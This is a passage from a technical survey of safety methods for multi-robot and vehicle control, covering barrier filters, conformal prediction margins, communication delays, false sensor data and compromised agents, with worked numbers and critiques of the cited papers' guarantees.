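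*Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a line of cars in which only some are automated. In the simulation, seven cars follow a lead car, and the second and fourth of the seven are automated. A learned policy proposes accelerations for the automated cars, and a barrier filter corrects them so that each car stays at least 0.3 seconds behind the one in front. The automated cars cannot control a human driver who speeds up behind them, but they can both accelerate to make room. This requires predicting what the driver will do, so a neural network estimates each driver's acceleration in advance, and the filter tightens its constraints by a margin based on a conformal bound with ε = 1%.

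In tests with emergencies of varying strength and length, the filter increased the range of sudden braking ahead that the platoon could handle safely by nearly 100% compared with the learned policy alone. It increased the range for irrational acceleration by a driver behind by nearly 70%. In ordinary driving behind a lead car whose speed fluctuated, the filter raised the automated cars' average time headway from 1.98 to 2.10 seconds and the platoon's average speed error by 21%, from 3.17 to 3.83 m/s.

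Most of the safety gain probably came from the filter rather than the conformal bounds, although the comparison switched both on together and so can't separate their effects. In a case study of the accelerating driver, the filter prevented a collision even without the bounds, and adding them improved safety only slightly.

The guarantee is also weaker than Zhou and colleagues state. They conclude that the platoon stays in its safe set with probability 99%, but the 1% applies to each prediction separately. At ten predictions per second, the bound fails about ten times in 100 seconds on average. A failure causes a collision only if the car has no margin left, but the theorem does not rule that out. The constraints that protect the human-driven cars are soft, so the filter may break them at a penalty when they conflict with the automated cars' safety. The emergencies also differed fundamentally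 from the training scenarios. If the calibration data contained only ordinary driving, exchangeability would fail in these emergencies, where the bound matters most.

### When people react to the controller

Exchangeability can fail even if traffic conditions stay the same, because people respond to the machine. Suppose a car keeps 2 m away from a pedestrian's predicted path, and the data show that 0.8 m would have been enough. If the car now passes at 0.8 m, the pedestrian may swerve, and the old data would then no longer describe the pedestrian's behavior.

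Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore limit how fast the margin may shrink. Let r be the present margin and q the margin that the latest data support. The new margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ bounds how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each metre by which the margin changes. If q is below r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.25, the car may reduce its margin to 1.04 m. It then collects new data and repeats the calculation.

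With 95% confidence in each round of data, every new plan is safe with probability at least 90%. This guarantee requires an initial safety margin and a valid κ below 1, and the convergence theorem requires κ below one third. The designer must therefore know in advance how strongly people can react, although conformal prediction is attractive because it needs no model of their behaviour.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the margin settled at about 0.78 m, and the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region at the intended rate of 90%. When the car simply adopted the latest q, that rate dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds. It also collapsed with a margin of 0.54 m that did not account for the new data. The safety proof no longer applied once the pedestrian left the region, although this did not mean the car hit the pedestrian, who was simulated to move away from it.

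A second test put one drone among five others. Its margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, and its reward for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68. No drones collided under any of the rules tested, including those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions. The convergence theorem did not cover this test because κ was 0.6, but the margin still stabilised.

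The method in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly as the surrounding agents react, and the paper gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

### Late and lost messages

Teammates that follow the rules can still collide if they act on old information. A neighbour with a top speed of 2 m/s may be 0.2 m closer than a message from 0.1 s ago indicates. A filter can subtract this distance from the reported gap if the designer knows the longest possible delay. If messages stop, the margin it needs grows by 2 m every second.

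Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, build a waiting period into the planning of a drone team. Each drone plans its own trajectory whenever it likes, without waiting for the others:

1. It computes a new trajectory that avoids all those it has received, and broadcasts it as a candidate.
2. For a fixed time, it continues to follow its old trajectory and checks the candidate against every message that arrives.
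3. If it finds no conflict, it commits to the new trajectory and announces this. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.

The waiting period must be at least as long as the maximum delay. Suppose drone A broadcasts a candidate, and drone B then broadcasts one that conflicts with it. A's message reaches B within the maximum delay, and B keeps checking for at least that long after its own broadcast, so B discovers the conflict before it commits. With a shorter waiting period, both drones could commit before either had heard from the other.

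In simulations with delays, this method generated collision-free trajectories in 100% of cases, compared with 83% for the next best method in which each drone plans independently and on its own schedule. In flight tests, six drones avoided each other and two moving obstacles at up to 5.8 m/s. Messages took 50 ms on average, but the slowest took 483 ms, during which a drone at top speed covers 2.8 m. A guarantee must cover the slowest message, so each drone may have to follow an outdated plan for almost ten times as long as the average delay would require.

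The method does not handle messages that never arrive. Kondo and colleagues describe an alternative, AsyncBVC, that tolerates lost messages and needs no limit on message delay. Its drones stay behind separating planes computed earlier, which can restrict their routes more than necessary.

A learned controller can instead estimate where its neighbours are now. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, found that training a barrier-based controller as if messages arrived instantly can severely degrade safety. They gave each robot a second network that predicts a neighbour's current state from its last message and the age of that message, and alternated between training the predictor and the controller. This made the robots significantly safer under delay. The improvement depends on neighbours behaving predictably, and any prediction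 error would need its own safety margin.

The effect of a delay also depends on the traffic pattern. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) simulated 150 drones with delays of 1 to 5 seconds. In two traffic patterns, the success rate fell only from about 96% to just above 92%. In the third, drones flew directly towards each other and had less time to react, so the success rate dropped noticeably.

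### False sensor readings

Small sensor errors weaken a barrier filter's guarantee by a predictable amount. If a sensor overstates the gap h by at most e, the filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −α(h + e) instead of dh/dt ≥ −αh. By the usual exponential argument, h + e then never turns negative, so h never falls below −e. For agents that set their speed directly, adding 10 cm to the required distance covers a sensor error of up to 10 cm.

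The error in false network data may have no limit, because a corrupted message can report any position. An agent can reject a report that implies an impossible speed or contradicts its own sensors, but a small or gradual falsification may pass both checks.

A learned policy without a filter offers no comparable protection, since a small change in a neural network's input can greatly alter its output. Training under a cost limit doesn't prevent this. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish safe reinforcement learning, which handles explicit constraints, from robust reinforcement learning, which handles uncertainty and adversarial disturbances.

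In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) measured how four constrained learners (MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, HASAC-Lag and WCMASAC) respond to false observations after training. In a simulated robot-hand task with six agents, they added small errors to the observations of three agents. The errors were either random or chosen by an attacker with full knowledge of the team's policies. The table gives the average safety cost per run, and its fourth column shows the results for the most harmful targeted errors.

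| Learner | Cost without errors | Random errors | Targeted errors | Reward, without errors → with targeted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66 | 129 | 130 | 526 → 538 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 21 | 619 → 627 |
| WCMASAC | 7 | 8 | 26 | 633 → 635 |
| HASAC-Lag | 27 | 47 | 50 | 543 → 586 |

MACPO's cost nearly doubled under random errors, so an ordinary sensor fault could cause such an increase without an attacker. Random errors raised the cost to 96 even when only one agent was faulty. These averages are rough, because MACPO's cost varied by 30 to 46 between runs with random errors. MAPPO-Lagrangian had violations under targeted errors but none under random ones, so a test with only random noise would have missed this weakness.

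The targeted errors did not reduce the reward in any of the four cases, so an operator who monitors only the team's task performance would not notice them. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the critic's predicted safety cost with the actual cost, and training policies to withstand false observations, but they did not test either defence.

They also prove an upper limit on the cost that false observations can add in a single step. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the errors and to the square of the number of affected agents, so it is nine times as high for three affected agents as for one. The measured cost over a whole run rose much less steeply. Under the most harmful targeted errors, the cost for MAPPO-Lagrangian was 8 with one affected agent, 11 with two and 21 with three. Larger errors did not always cause more violations.

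### Compromised agents

An attacker who controls an agent completely can choose whichever action brings the team closest to a violation. Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, proves that the healthy agents can still keep the team in its safe set if, in every state, they have actions that satisfy the barrier condition against the worst the hostile agents can do. The healthy agents must also know the whole team's state at each control step.

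The proof includes a margin for finite time steps. In the example with α = 1 per second, two agents with a top speed of 2 m/s can change their gap by up to 0.2 m during a step of 0.05 s. The permitted rate αh can therefore change by 0.2 m/s before the next update, so the condition requires an extra 0.2 m/s of speed. At a gap of 0.4 m, agent 2 must back away at 1.8 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. Close to contact, it would need about 2.2 m/s, so the theorem does not cover a defender that is only as fast as its attacker.

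Usevitch reports no experiments, so the loss in performance is unknown. The theorem also assumes that the set of hostile agents is known. *Beyond Robustness* describes the same limitation in an earlier barrier method, which required the healthy agents to know which agents were hostile.

Knowing only that at most one neighbour is hostile doesn't help an agent avoid collisions. Any neighbour could be the hostile one, so the agent must take full responsibility for avoiding each of them, as if all were hostile. A limit on the number of hostile agents does help with constraints that depend on many agents together. For example, a radio network in which every robot has several independent links can tolerate the loss of any one robot.

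Robots that break down are easier to handle than hostile ones, but working robots still have to give way to them. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) replaces fixed priorities with a matrix that describes how the robots yield to each other. It derives conditions on this matrix and on the robots' ordinary controller that rule out deadlock, and the simulated team coped with robot failures. The filter may miss the barrier condition by a bounded amount, which a larger safety distance makes up for. No choice of penalty in the filter can remove the part of this shortfall caused by the robots' limited braking.

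Limited acceleration also changes the opening example, in which agent 2 could reach 2 m/s at once. If agent 2 starts from rest and accelerates at 6 m/s², it takes 0.33 s to match agent 1's speed. The gap shrinks by 0.33 m in that time, leaving 0.07 m of the original 0.4 m. If agent 2 also takes 0.1 s to notice the fault, the gap shrinks by another 0.2 m and agent 1 hits it. Agent 2 would have needed an initial gap of more than 0.53 m to avoid the collision.
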